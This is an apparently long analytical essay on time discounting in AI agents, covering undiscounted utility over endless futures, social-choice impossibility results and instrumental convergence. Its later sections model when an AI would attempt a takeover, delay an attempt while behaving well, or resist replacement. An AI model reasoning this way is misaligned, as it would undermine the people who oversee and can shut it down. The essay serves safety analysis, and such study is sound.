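Bostrom thought that delay would still lose an enormous amount of value with some discounting. His preference for safety over speed is more sensitive to the discount rate. Suppose an agent can start a permanent stream of utility now with a 99% chance of success, or wait and be certain of success. It should wait no more than a year if its pure discount rate is 1% a year, and no more than ten years if the rate is 0.1%.

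*Beyond Existential Risk* accepts that the far future matters most but argues that other things about it besides survival are worth influencing. In one of its examples, a strong world government would remove a 1% risk that terrorists kill everyone with bioweapons, but its authoritarian rule would make civilisation 5% worse at every later time. A time-neutral agent should reject such a government, because the expected loss is about five times the expected gain. If this is right, the agent would also care a great deal about which values and institutions become permanent.

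### Exponential discounting against polynomial growth

An agent that spreads through space at a constant speed in all directions reaches a volume that grows as the cube of time. Suppose the utility available each year grows the same way, so year 200 offers eight times as much as year 100. The table shows how much weight such a future gets at different pure rates.

| Pure rate | Year with the greatest weighted utility | Share of the total beyond year 1,000 |
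|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 | about 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1% | about 300 | about 1% |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 98% |
| 0%, ending after a billion years | the last | all but 10⁻²⁴ |

At a 1% discount rate, total utility is finite even if the future never ends, but at a zero rate it is finite only if we choose an end date. If that date is a billion years away, the first 1,000 years are a millionth of the time. Because cumulative utility grows as the fourth power of time, those years contain (10⁻⁶)⁴ = 10⁻²⁴ of the total.

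If utility grows as tⁿ, any positive constant discount rate eventually overcomes the growth, however large n is. Utility rises by a fraction of about n/t from year t to the next, and this fraction shrinks towards zero, while the discount removes the same fraction every year. Weighted utility therefore keeps falling once t is greater than n divided by the rate. But at a rate of one in a billion per year, weighted utility would keep rising for about three billion years if utility grows as t³.

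*Rationalists don't care about the future*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses this result to argue that rational agents who discount have almost no reason to care about the distant future. Its example is a civilisation that spreads from the centre of the Milky Way at the speed of light and gets utility from every star it holds. The galaxy is flat, so the number of stars held grows only about as the square of time. In the post's calculation, the weight on utility halves every ten years, because investments double in value about that often, and the first ten years account for about 97% of the total discounted utility.

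A commenter redid the integral and found that the post had the result backwards, since the first ten years hold only 3.3% of the total. Even after this correction, the distant future adds little. About 99% of the total arrives within 120 years, when the civilisation has covered 120 of the 50,000 light-years to the edge of the galaxy.

The commenters' better objections concern the discount rate. Investors might want a 7% annual return because money can grow at 7%, even if they care just as much about later utility. In that case, the discount should last only as long as the growth does. If physics will end exponential growth, as the post assumes, today's returns can't justify exponential discounting forever.

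Other commenters doubted the physics. Suppose an agent with a 1% pure rate thinks there is a 99% chance that utility grows as the cube of time and a 1% chance that some undiscovered process lets it grow by 2% a year forever. In the second case, weighted utility rises by about 1% every year, so the far future dominates the agent's plans. Discounting keeps the present important only if the agent is certain, or nearly certain, that such growth is impossible.

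### A yearly risk of destruction

A constant yearly risk of destruction reduces the weight of future utility in the same way as a pure discount rate, but a time-neutral agent would give up much more than a discounting one to lower that risk. A time-neutral agent that gets one unit of utility a year and faces a 0.1% yearly risk of destruction can expect about 1,000 units in total.

If this agent could permanently halve the risk, its expected total would double to 2,000, so it should be willing to give up as much as half of its utility in every future year to do so. If its yearly utility grew as the cube of time, halving the risk would multiply the total by 16, and it should be willing to give up as much as fifteen-sixteenths. An agent with a constant stream, the same risk and a pure rate of 1% should be willing to give up less than 5%.

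Safety for a single year is worth much less if the danger then returns. If the risk is 0.1% every year, the expected future is worth about 1,000 years of utility, so removing this year's risk gains about one year of utility. The gain is the same at a higher annual risk, because the expected future is proportionally shorter. If the risk instead fell to one in a billion per year after this year, removing this year's 0.1% risk would gain about a million years of utility. Bostrom's conclusion therefore requires a good prospect that the risk will become very low, as well as a long possible future. A superintelligent agent might be able to make the risk that low, which would give it a strong reason to try if it were time-neutral.

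### Uncertainty about the rate

Even slight doubt about the right discount rate can restore the importance of the far future. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) showed that a planner who doesn't know what interest rates will be centuries from now should average the discount weights, not the rates. If rates of 1% and 5% are equally likely, the weights after 100 years are 0.37 and 0.0076. Their average is 0.19, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.7%, below the average rate of 3%. After 500 years the equivalent rate is about 1.1%. As the horizon lengthens, the high-rate case contributes less to the average, so the equivalent rate falls towards the lowest rate the planner thinks possible.

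In *Declining Discount Rates*, Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014) credit Weitzman with developing the declining discount rate and note that the United Kingdom and France have adopted declining schedules.

The same averaging has more dramatic results for the pure rate. Suppose an AI gives 99% credence to a pure rate of 1% and 1% credence to a rate of zero. Its weight on utility t years ahead is:

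0.99/1.01^t + 0.01

The first term falls below the second after about 460 years, and from then on the zero-rate view supplies most of the weight. Over a billion years, it supplies 99.999% of the total. Lower credence in a zero rate only delays the crossing, by about 230 years for each factor of ten, so a credence of one in a million moves it to about year 1,390.

In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, Weitzman (2011) found that the expected discounted damage from climate change in his model approached infinity when he allowed even an infinitesimal probability that the pure rate is close to zero. The result also depends on his assumptions about damage and about the chance of extreme warming.

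This argument is weaker when applied to the pure rate, because two moral views have no common unit. In Weitzman's 1998 argument, a dollar today is the same dollar whatever interest rates turn out to be, so the planner can add the cases together. The formula above sets the scale by giving one unit of utility today the same importance under both views. One could instead give the whole billion-year future the same total weight under both views. Nearly all of the 1% view's weight then falls on the next few centuries, while the zero-rate view puts a billionth of its weight on each year. The crossing moves to about year 2,080, and the zero-rate view supplies just 1% of the total weight.

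*Beyond Existential Risk* describes both methods among several ways of comparing theories of value. It reports no consensus on which is correct, or even on whether such comparisons are meaningful. So a designer who builds uncertainty about the pure rate into an AI also has to choose a scale, and this choice can matter more than the credences.

### An agent that waits for ages

A time-neutral agent might leave its resources unused for a hundred times the present age of the universe. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that alien civilisations are doing this now, which would explain why astronomers see no sign of them. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

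Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which is proportional to the temperature of whatever absorbs the waste heat. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will level off at roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and a given amount of energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. The mass-energy of the Earth alone could then power more computation than the mass-energy of the entire observable universe could now.

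The gain from waiting is huge but grows slowly, by about 5% per billion years. If an agent's utility is proportional to computation, it should wait only if its pure discount rate plus the yearly risk of losing its store is below that growth rate. Sandberg and colleagues expect advanced civilisations to be patient enough, because they will have removed most dangers and because impatient ones would never start projects on this scale. A civilisation that discounts by its own experienced time could also switch itself off and not experience the wait.

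The civilisation would expand before it began waiting, since the growth of the universe will carry most matter out of reach. It could let the stars burn in the meantime, because fusion uses up less than a thousandth of their mass. Without the temperature floor, the agent would always gain by postponing its computation further.

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reject the physics behind the hypothesis. They argue that a computer does not have to send its waste into the radiation of space. The universe contains many objects at different temperatures. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can erase bits, leaving the disorder in the cold one, until the two temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the objects are from equilibrium at the start, so waiting for space to cool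 does not increase that number.

Waiting would become worthwhile only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference. Until then, the cooling of space gives it an extra reason to seize matter, even if that matter is cold and inert. It could build containers from the matter, trap some of space's cold radiation in them, and run an engine between that radiation and its own warmer stores. The engine would leave the disorder in the trapped radiation, so the civilisation could erase more bits without waiting. Bennett and colleagues caution that a more realistic model of the universe might remove even the late incentive to wait.

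This seems to be the stronger argument, at least for a universe with as many unused temperature differences as ours, but it doesn't make the agent less patient. A civilisation with a zero pure rate would sleep for a trillion years if Sandberg and colleagues were right, and could start computing at once if their critics were right, so an observer could not predict its activity from its pure rate alone. On both accounts, it would first acquire as much matter as it could.

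### What happens to people alive now

People alive today would count for very little in such an agent's calculations, even if it cared about everyone's welfare equally. On Bostrom's cautious estimate, delaying space colonisation by a thousandth of a second would lose more potential lives than there are people on Earth. If the supercluster stayed inhabited for a billion years, about 10³⁰ people could live there. An AI that maximised total welfare should be willing to sacrifice everyone alive to make that future more likely by one part in 10²⁰.

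The AI might neglect people. It could leave a disease uncured for fifty years because its computers were slightly more useful for reducing some long-term risk. *Rationalists don't care about the future* warns that an AI without discounting might even kill 90% of the population if it thought those people endangered a critical transition.

One reply is that the AI would need people's help and would lose it by treating them badly. That may be true of an AI that depends on human engineers and power stations, but this dependence protects people only as long as they are useful.

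Another option is to change whose welfare counts. Bostrom considers a version of utilitarianism that counts only people who exist now or will exist anyway, and sees no loss in the absence of people who are never born. An AI with this objective would have strong reason to look after the living. It would also want to develop technology quickly so that they live to benefit from it, and it would accept some additional risk of extinction to save them from dying of old age. Designers who think extinction would be a tragedy for reasons beyond the deaths it involves may not want to accept that risk.

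A commenter on the LessWrong post proposes bargaining. If Alice would give all of a charity budget to the ballet and her husband Bob would give it all to conservation, they can split the money, although neither would do so alone. An AI could similarly divide resources between present and future people, without adding everyone's welfare into one sum. The present generation's share could be generous and still take very little from the future, because reserving the Sun and its planets for people now alive and their descendants would use one star in 10¹³.

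An AI that maximised the undiscounted total would not give up even this share, because one star in 10¹³ could support about 10¹⁷ of the 10³⁰ future lives. Designers would have to write the share into its objective. They would also need a firm rule against killing, since a guaranteed share of resources does not protect people the AI regards as a threat to the long-term future.

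## Undiscounted totals over an endless future

A time-neutral agent can rank plans by their total utility if the future is finite, even if it lasts a billion years. If the future never ends, the totals may all be infinite. Suppose one plan yields 1 unit of utility every year and another yields 2:

(1, 1, 1, 1, …)

(2, 2, 2, 2, …)

Suppose one plan yields 1 unit of utility every year forever and another yields 2. The second plan is better in every year, but both undiscounted totals are infinite, so an agent that compares only totals has no reason to choose it. If the agent discounted utility at a pure rate of 1% a year, the totals would be 101 and 202, and it would choose the second plan.

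Some utility streams have no total. If utility runs −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on, the running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of an environment with this stream, in which no agent has a well-defined undiscounted value.

Even a tiny chance of an endless future can make expected totals infinite. If every plan leaves a one-in-a-trillion chance of a stream like (1, 1, 1, …), every plan has an infinite expected total. Counting utility only up to a fixed date would keep the totals finite. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) points out, a planner who does this must still decide what to leave behind in case the world goes on, and that requires looking past the date.

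### Bliss and overtaking

Ramsey assumed a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he called "bliss", and avoided infinite totals by looking for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. Suppose bliss is 10 units a year. One plan falls short by 5 units in its first year, then by 2.5, then by 1.25 and so on, for a total shortfall of 10. A second plan falls short by 8 units in its first year and stays at bliss from then on, for a total of 8. Both plans have infinite total utility, but Ramsey's rule ranks the second higher, despite its worse first year.

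The rule fails if plans approach bliss too slowly. If the shortfall in year *n* is 10/*n*, it shrinks towards zero, but its total is still infinite. The rule also can't rank a plan that yields 5 units a year forever against one that yields 6. And if utility has no upper limit, there is no bliss level from which to measure a shortfall. Ramsey dismissed this possibility because he thought economic causes alone could never give people more than a certain finite rate of enjoyment. Such a limit is plausible for a human family, but not for an AI that has linear utility and keeps acquiring resources.

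Later economists proposed the overtaking criterion, which doesn't need an upper limit. One stream is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. For example, (2, 2, 2, …) is ahead of (1, 1, 1, …) from the start. The stream (0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, …) falls three units behind (1, 1, 1, …), catches up in year 6 and leads from year 7 onwards, so it is also better.

This criterion leaves some pairs of streams unranked. The table follows an example from the HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions*.

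| Running total after year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, …) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4, …) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The lead changes every year forever, so neither stream overtakes the other. Zame (2007) notes in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that if every year's utility is a random number between 0 and 1, the overtaking criterion leaves almost all pairs of streams unranked. The gap between two running totals then behaves like a random walk, which keeps crossing zero.

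### Long-run averages and Blackwell optimality

An agent could instead maximise its long-run average utility per step. This average is the total over the first N steps divided by N, in the limit as N grows. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, gives an agent a choice between two repeating rounds. A printer round yields an average of 1 unit per step, and a longer mail round yields 2. An agent that maximises the average chooses the mail round, while a discounting agent with a gamma below about 0.80 chooses the printer round because its reward comes sooner.

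The long-run average takes no account of any finite stretch of suffering, however long or severe. Suppose a plan yields −1,000 units a year for a million years and then 1 unit a year forever. After N years, its average is:

1 − 1,001,000,000/N

As N grows, the fraction shrinks to zero and the average approaches 1. An agent that maximises the average is therefore indifferent between this plan and one that yields 1 unit every year from the start. If it governed a society, it would have no reason to spare anyone alive in the first million years. It would also disregard an endless series of benefits if they came rarely enough. One extra unit in each of the years 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on adds only about √N units by year N, so the long-run average stays the same.

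Blackwell optimality takes account of these finite differences. A plan is Blackwell-optimal if, for some threshold below 1, it has the highest discounted total at every gamma between that threshold and 1. For example, the streams (2, 0, 2, 0, …) and (0, 2, 0, 2, …) both average 1, but the second stream's discounted total is gamma times the first's, so the first is better at every gamma below 1. Blackwell optimality also ranks the two streams in the table, because (0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4, …) has the higher discounted total at every gamma above about 0.62.

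Schneckenreither splits the discounted value of a plan into three parts:

average/(1 − γ) + bias + error

The bias is the total by which the plan's rewards exceed or fall short of their long-run average, and the error shrinks to zero as gamma approaches 1. Because the average is divided by a number close to zero, it outweighs the bias and the error, so the agent compares averages first and considers the bias only if the averages are equal. The million years of suffering lower the bias by about a billion units, so a Blackwell-optimal agent would avoid them, all else being equal. But it would accept them to raise utility by a millionth of a unit in every later year, even though that gain would take about 10¹⁵ years to make up for the loss.

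No single gamma is close enough to 1 for every problem, so designers can't guarantee Blackwell optimality just by choosing a high one. A Blackwell-optimal plan always exists if the world has finitely many possible states and the agent has finitely many actions, but it may not exist otherwise. For example, one plan might be better than its rival by one unit a year for 10 years, worse by one unit a year for the next 1,000, better again for the next 100,000, and so on. As gamma approaches 1, the agent's horizon extends through these periods and its preference between the two plans keeps switching.

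### Limits on any impartial ranking

Economists have proved that any complete ranking of endless streams is problematic if it meets two modest conditions. The first is impartiality, which here means passing Diamond's swapping test. The second is the Pareto condition, under which raising utility at one or more steps without lowering it at any other always makes a stream better.

Impartiality would contradict the Pareto condition if it covered every rearrangement, not just those of finitely many steps. The streams (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) each contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so each is a rearrangement of the other, and impartiality would rank them equally. But the Pareto condition ranks the latter higher, because it is better at the second step and no worse at any other.

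Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that impatience can follow from conditions that don't mention it. A ranking must favour earlier utility in at least some cases if it gives each stream a number that changes only slightly when utilities change slightly, responds to what happens at the first step, and keeps two streams in the same order when an identical first step is removed from both. Diamond proved in 1965 that a complete, impartial ranking that satisfies the Pareto condition can't be continuous, so arbitrarily small changes at each step must sometimes reverse it. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra (2003) dropped continuity and found that no impartial ranking that satisfies the Pareto condition can give every stream a number, with higher numbers for better streams.

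Their result holds even if the utility at each step can only be 0 or 1. To outline the proof, suppose some function W assigns a number to each stream. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, one for each step.

1. For every real number r between 0 and 1, build a stream x(r) that has a 1 at each step whose fraction is less than r and a 0 at every other step. Change one of its 0s to a 1, and call the result y(r). By the Pareto condition W(y(r)) is greater than W(x(r)), so there is a gap between the two numbers.
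2. Take any larger number s. The stream x(s) has all the 1s of x(r) and infinitely many more, because infinitely many fractions lie between r and s. The stream y(r) has only one more 1 than x(r). If x(s) has a 0 at that step, swap the extra 1 to a step where x(s) has a 1. By impartiality the swap makes no difference, and x(s) is now better at some steps and worse at none. So W(x(s)) is greater than W(y(r)).
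3. The gaps for r and s therefore don't overlap. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so W can't exist.

An agent could still have a complete ranking without numbers, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that suitable rankings exist. He started from the pairs that the two conditions settle and extended the ranking to all the others. The extension relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume infinitely many selections without giving a rule for making them. Zame proved that no weaker axiom in ordinary use is enough and that nobody can "explicitly describe" such a ranking, so a programmer couldn't write one into an AI.

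Zame also claimed that any such ranking must treat almost all pairs of streams as equally good. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, disproved this claim by showing that a ranking with almost no ties exists, but Zame's other results remain valid. The ranking with almost no ties also depends on the axiom of choice.

Designers could weaken the Pareto condition. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) apply the condition only when one stream is no worse than another at any step and better at all but finitely many. The better stream must then rank higher. An impartial numerical score satisfying this condition exists unless the possible utility levels include a set ordered like the integers, with no highest or lowest member. The numbers between 0 and 1 include such a set (…, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2,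 2/3, 3/4, …), so a complete ranking again can't be constructed for them. The levels 1, 2, 3, … don't include such a set, and neither does the finite list of numbers that a computer can store in 32 bits.

For streams made up of the levels 1, 2, 3, …, Dubey and Laguzzi construct a score that favours the stream with fewer 1s. If both streams have the same finite number of 1s, it favours the one with fewer 2s, and so on. An agent using this score would make some strange choices. It would prefer (2, 2, 2, …) to (1, 100, 100, 100, …) because the second stream has one bad step. It would also be indifferent between (1, 5, 1, 5, …) and (1, 2, 1, 2, …), because both contain infinitely many 1s and the score then ignores all higher levels.

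### When no plan is best

Even if an agent can compare all its plans, there may be no best one. The philosopher John Pollock imagined an immortal drinker with a bottle of wine that improves every day. Suppose the wine is worth *n* units if he opens it on day *n*, and nothing if he never does. Whatever day he chooses, the next would have been better, but always waiting is the worst plan. With a gamma of 0.99 per day, he would open the bottle after about 100 days, when discounting starts to outweigh the improvement.

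There is still no best day to open the wine if its quality approaches a limit without ever reaching it, as the reward does in a similar example from Lattimore and Hutter. The limit does make the problem less serious, because the drinker can wait until he has almost nothing left to gain. If quality rises without limit, then whichever day he opens the bottle, there is no limit to how much more he could have gained by waiting.

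The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar problem to the economist David Gale. A society must share one cake that never goes stale among infinitely many generations. Because of diminishing returns, more equal shares are always better, but the only way to give everyone an equal share is to give everyone nothing. If the utility of a slice is the square root of its size, a cake of size 1 yields 10 units when 100 generations share it equally and 100 units when 10,000 do. A time-neutral AI with a fixed store of energy and diminishing returns would likewise always gain by using the energy more slowly, though it would gain nothing if it never used any.

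In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argue that when an agent faces an infinite series of choices, much depends on whether it can bind itself to the whole series in advance. A drinker who commits to drinking on day 1,000 gets 1,000 units, while one who decides again each morning may never drink. Committing lets the drinker avoid the worst outcome, but gives him no reason to choose day 1,000 over day 1,001.

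Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied a related puzzle called the procrastination problem. An agent gets one unit of utility if it ever presses a button, no matter when. Each day it reasons that its future self has the same goal and will press the button, so it can safely wait until tomorrow. Its future self reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button.

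Unlike the wine drinker, this agent has many best plans, since pressing the button on any day earns the full unit. It fails to press the button because it relies on its future self's reasoning, which relies on the reasoning of a still later self, and so on forever. This matters for a self-improving AI, which has to decide when to trust a successor that reasons much as it does. Any positive pure rate would give the agent a reason to press the button today. A time-neutral agent could get the same result with a rule to choose the earliest of several equally good dates.

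### Allowing only finite totals

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter kept the undiscounted sum and restricted the agent's possible environments instead. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines an agent's intelligence by the total reward it can expect across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. They wanted a single definition, and each value of gamma would have given a different one. They also noted that for every horizon, some task needs a longer one.

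In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter explain that discounting keeps the total reward finite and determines how much earlier rewards count relative to later ones. They replace it with the requirement that an environment's total reward never exceed 1. An environment may give rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, or nothing for a million steps and then 1, but it may not give 1 at every step forever. The agent adds up the rewards without discounting them, so any preference for earlier results has to come from the rewards themselves.

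This limit seems natural for a game such as chess but less so for the universe as a whole. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* answers that a reward is someone's interpretation of the state of the world, not something the universe gives to particular agents, so the limit applies to the agent's goal. That seems right, but whoever writes the goal still faces the original problem. If a designer wants an AI to value every year of an endless peace, she has to give later years smaller and smaller rewards, which amounts to discounting.

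Lattimore and Hutter point out that the approach allows much more complex preferences over time than a discount function does. However, it gives designers no explicit way to adjust how far ahead the agent looks. It is also hard to apply, because nobody can tell in general whether a program will keep its total reward within the limit. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore uses undiscounted rewards over trials of a fixed length. It rejects geometric discounting for long trials because such discounting gives the least weight to the later steps, when the agent has probably learned the most.

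### Should designers cut the future short?

In 2008 Yudkowsky criticised AI designers who planned to give their systems a thousand-year horizon because they couldn't make their mathematics work for an infinite future. He wrote that such an AI would be willing to blow up the galaxy as long as the explosion came at least 1,001 years later. He also objected to limiting an AI's utility to make the mathematics easier, arguing that this could cause infinite damage if the designer's own values have no limit.

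One defence of the thousand-year horizon is that people alive in its last year wouldn't want to live in a galaxy that was about to explode. An AI that served their wishes until the horizon would therefore have a reason to prevent the explosion. But such an AI would protect later people only from dangers that their predecessors know and care about.

A better reply to Yudkowsky is that tiny probabilities of huge payoffs could determine everything an AI with unbounded utility does. Suppose a stranger asks the AI to hand over a power station and promises 10¹⁰⁰ units of utility in return. Even if the AI thinks there is only a one in 10⁵⁰ chance that he will keep his word, the expected gain is 10⁵⁰ units, so it hands over the power station. If the AI became more sceptical, he could promise more. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Even a discounting AI faces it if the utility of a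 single step has no limit.

A limit on total utility would protect the AI from the stranger. If the limit were a million units, a one-in-10⁵⁰ chance could be worth at most 10⁻⁴⁴ units. Unlike a thousand-year horizon, the limit doesn't make the AI indifferent to what happens in a particular year, so the exploding galaxy is a much better argument against the horizon than against the limit. However, the AI would have no reason to prefer (2, 2, 2, …) to (1, 1, 1, …), since both reach the limit.

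Yudkowsky told designers to work out how to handle unbounded utility instead of avoiding it. But very large payoffs aren't the only source of the difficulty. An AI that gives every endless future a score must either favour some dates over others or treat some improvements as worthless, and Basu and Mitra's proof of this uses only the utilities 0 and 1.

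## Time horizon and the incentive to seek power

An agent can usually get more of whatever it wants with more money, more computers and fewer people able to stop it. An AI that proves theorems and an AI that plants trees would both benefit from a second data centre, and both would achieve less if somebody switched them off. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will therefore pursue many of the same means.

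In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AIs of almost any design would protect themselves from harm, keep others from altering their goals, and acquire resources. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) added that they would seek better reasoning and technology. Banning one of these behaviors might not help much. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro doubts that designers could stop an AI from improving itself by making it averse to changing its own code, because it might build other agents to run the improved version.

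The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. More power would help the agent achieve its goal.
2. Gaining or keeping power takes time, effort or risk, which the agent could have spent on the goal directly.
3. By the agent's own weights, the later benefits are worth more than the earlier costs.
4. The agent therefore seeks power.

The agent's time horizon matters at step 3. Bostrom's case for self-preservation starts from a goal that "extends some way into the future", since an agent has no reason to survive beyond the period it cares about. Omohundro thought that self-improvement could bring huge benefits because the changes last forever, but an agent that cares only about the current time step places no value on later benefits. Bostrom accepts that a very high discount rate could stop even an unopposed superintelligence from investing in new technology.

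Some formal versions of the argument assume a long horizon. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions and let an agent move resources between them. They show that the agent will strip a region it doesn't care about if it can use the resources to improve another. One of their examples of a worthwhile action is building solar panels, which use up energy at first and make up for it later. A myopic agent would never build the panels, but the agent in their model values only the final state of the universe, so output lost along the way doesn't affect its choice.

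### How much patience a takeover needs

A simple model can show how patient an agent must be before it tries to seize power. The model is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are not estimates.

An AI earns 1 unit of utility a year from its ordinary work. It could instead stop working for T years and try to take control of far more resources. With probability p it succeeds and earns m units a year from then on. Otherwise people shut it down and it earns nothing more. If it discounts at a yearly rate ρ, ordinary work forever is worth 1/ρ, and the attempt is worth p·m·e^(−ρT)/ρ. The attempt is therefore worth more if p·m·e^(−ρT) is greater than 1, or equivalently if:

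ρ < ln(pm)/T

An attempt might last 10 years, have a 10% chance of success and bring in 1,000 units a year if it succeeds. The AI will then try if its discount rate is below ln(100)/10, or about 46% a year. This rate compounds continuously; with the yearly compounding used in the earlier sections, the limit is 58%. An AI with a continuous rate of 40% has an effective horizon of only two and a half years, yet it would give up ten years of output and accept a 90% chance that people shut it down. The table shows the value of the attempt as a multiple of that of ordinary work.

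| Pure rate | Attempt lasts 2 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 90 | 74 |
| 5% | 90 | 61 | 22 |
| 20% | 67 | 14 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 37 | 0.67 | 0.00003 |

Moderate discounting does not deter this AI unless the attempt takes decades. The limit grows only with the logarithm of the prize, so a prize a thousand times larger raises it from 46% to 115%. The length of the attempt matters more, since halving it doubles the limit. A more capable AI would probably need less time and succeed more often, so a discount rate that deterred one version of an AI might fail to deter the next.

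With a fixed end date, by contrast, no prize would make the attempt worthwhile if the date is less than T years away, because every benefit would come too late to count. But this protection ends abruptly. An AI that weighs all years before the date equally would make the ten-year attempt if the date were more than about ten years and 37 days away. Designers who rely on a hard cut-off, as some proposals discussed later do, would need to know how quickly their AI could gain power.

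Discounting also need not stop an expansion that has already begun. Bostrom explains why an AI with a 1% discount rate might keep spreading through space even though it gives almost no weight to what happens in 100 million years. Seen from today, the benefit of launching one more probe then is tiny, but the value of the resources the launch would use is discounted just as heavily. Whether the launch is worthwhile depends on how soon the probe recovers those resources, and the answer can be the same in year 100 million as in year 1.

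### Waiting, fighting and cooperating

A patient AI may also put off an attempt that an impatient one would make immediately. Suppose the AI in the model can work normally for five years, after which its chance of success will be 20% instead of 10%. At a discount rate of 5%, trying now is worth 61 times as much as ordinary work, and waiting five years is worth 95 times as much. At 30%, trying now is worth 5 times as much and waiting only 3 times. The AI prefers to wait if its rate is below about 14%.

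A patient AI that expected its position to improve would have reason to wait before seeking power, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that it had no interest in power. If it expected its chances to fall instead, perhaps because people were improving their oversight or building rival AIs, it would have reason to hurry. Bostrom notes that an AI that starts late may find that competitors have already taken the resources within reach. He adds that nobody fully understands how such rivalry affects the case for instrumental convergence.

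*Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) considers AIs that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of success. A lower chance of success makes such an AI less dangerous if it fights, and also gives it less reason to fight. The AI compares the utility it expects from cooperation with what it expects from successful and failed aggression. Shulman suggests building AIs whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly predict that an AI will trade with others only while it gains more from trading than from taking what it wants.

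In the seizure model, people could offer the AI a higher income to give up the ten-year attempt. They would have to offer about 90 units a year if its discount rate were 1%, 61 at 5%, and 14 at 20%. So moderate discounting doesn't remove the incentive to seize power, but it can greatly reduce the income people would have to offer.

Limiting how much utility the AI can get in a year can also make cooperation attractive. If it could never get more than 5 units, a 10% chance of seizing power would give it an expected 0.5 units a year, less than it already gets. A time-neutral AI with a secure job would then have no reason to try to seize power.

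An AI that expects people to replace it is harder to satisfy. If people have a 5% chance of replacing it each year, a time-neutral AI expects about 20 more units from ordinary work. If a successful takeover would let it earn 5 units a year for 1,000 years, the attempt has an expected value of 500 units. The limit on yearly utility no longer deters the AI, because a takeover would also give it far more years. A credible promise to keep it running or a high discount rate would reduce this incentive.

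Bostrom also argues that an AI with a modest goal might keep gathering resources after achieving it. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then gather more resources to keep rechecking its count. The extra checks would hardly raise its expected utility, but it would have no reason to stop if they had no downside. This worry is less serious if gathering resources carries a real risk of shutdown. A modest goal therefore protects people best while they can still resist, and much less once the AI can gather resources without that risk.

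### Measuring power across many goals

The seizure model assumes a particular prize. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead ask how useful a situation is for goals in general. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward at each step that depends on the state it is in. They define the POWER of a state as, roughly, the average over many possible reward functions of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

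POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can obtain from state s, and R(s) is the reward for already being there. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step and keeps it finite as γ approaches 1.

In the paper's main example, an agent can enter the left room, enter the right room or shut down for good. It can never leave the room it chooses. Each room has an upper and a lower state. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state but must leave the upper state after one step.

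If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2 at every gamma, because the agent receives the same reward forever and that reward averages 1/2. The lower state of the right-hand room has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards. When gamma is near 0, the lower state of the left-hand room also has a POWER of 2/3, because the agent can reach the better state at the next step and gives almost no weight to later rewards.

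As gamma approaches 1, the POWER of the left-hand state falls to 7/12. Half the time the lower state has the better reward, so the agent stays there and gets 2/3 on average. The other half of the time the upper state is better, but the agent can occupy it only on every other step, so it alternates between average rewards of 2/3 and 1/3 and gets 1/2 per step. The mean of 2/3 and 1/2 is 7/12. POWER falls because a patient agent gives more weight than an impatient one to later steps, where the restriction on the upper state limits its reward.

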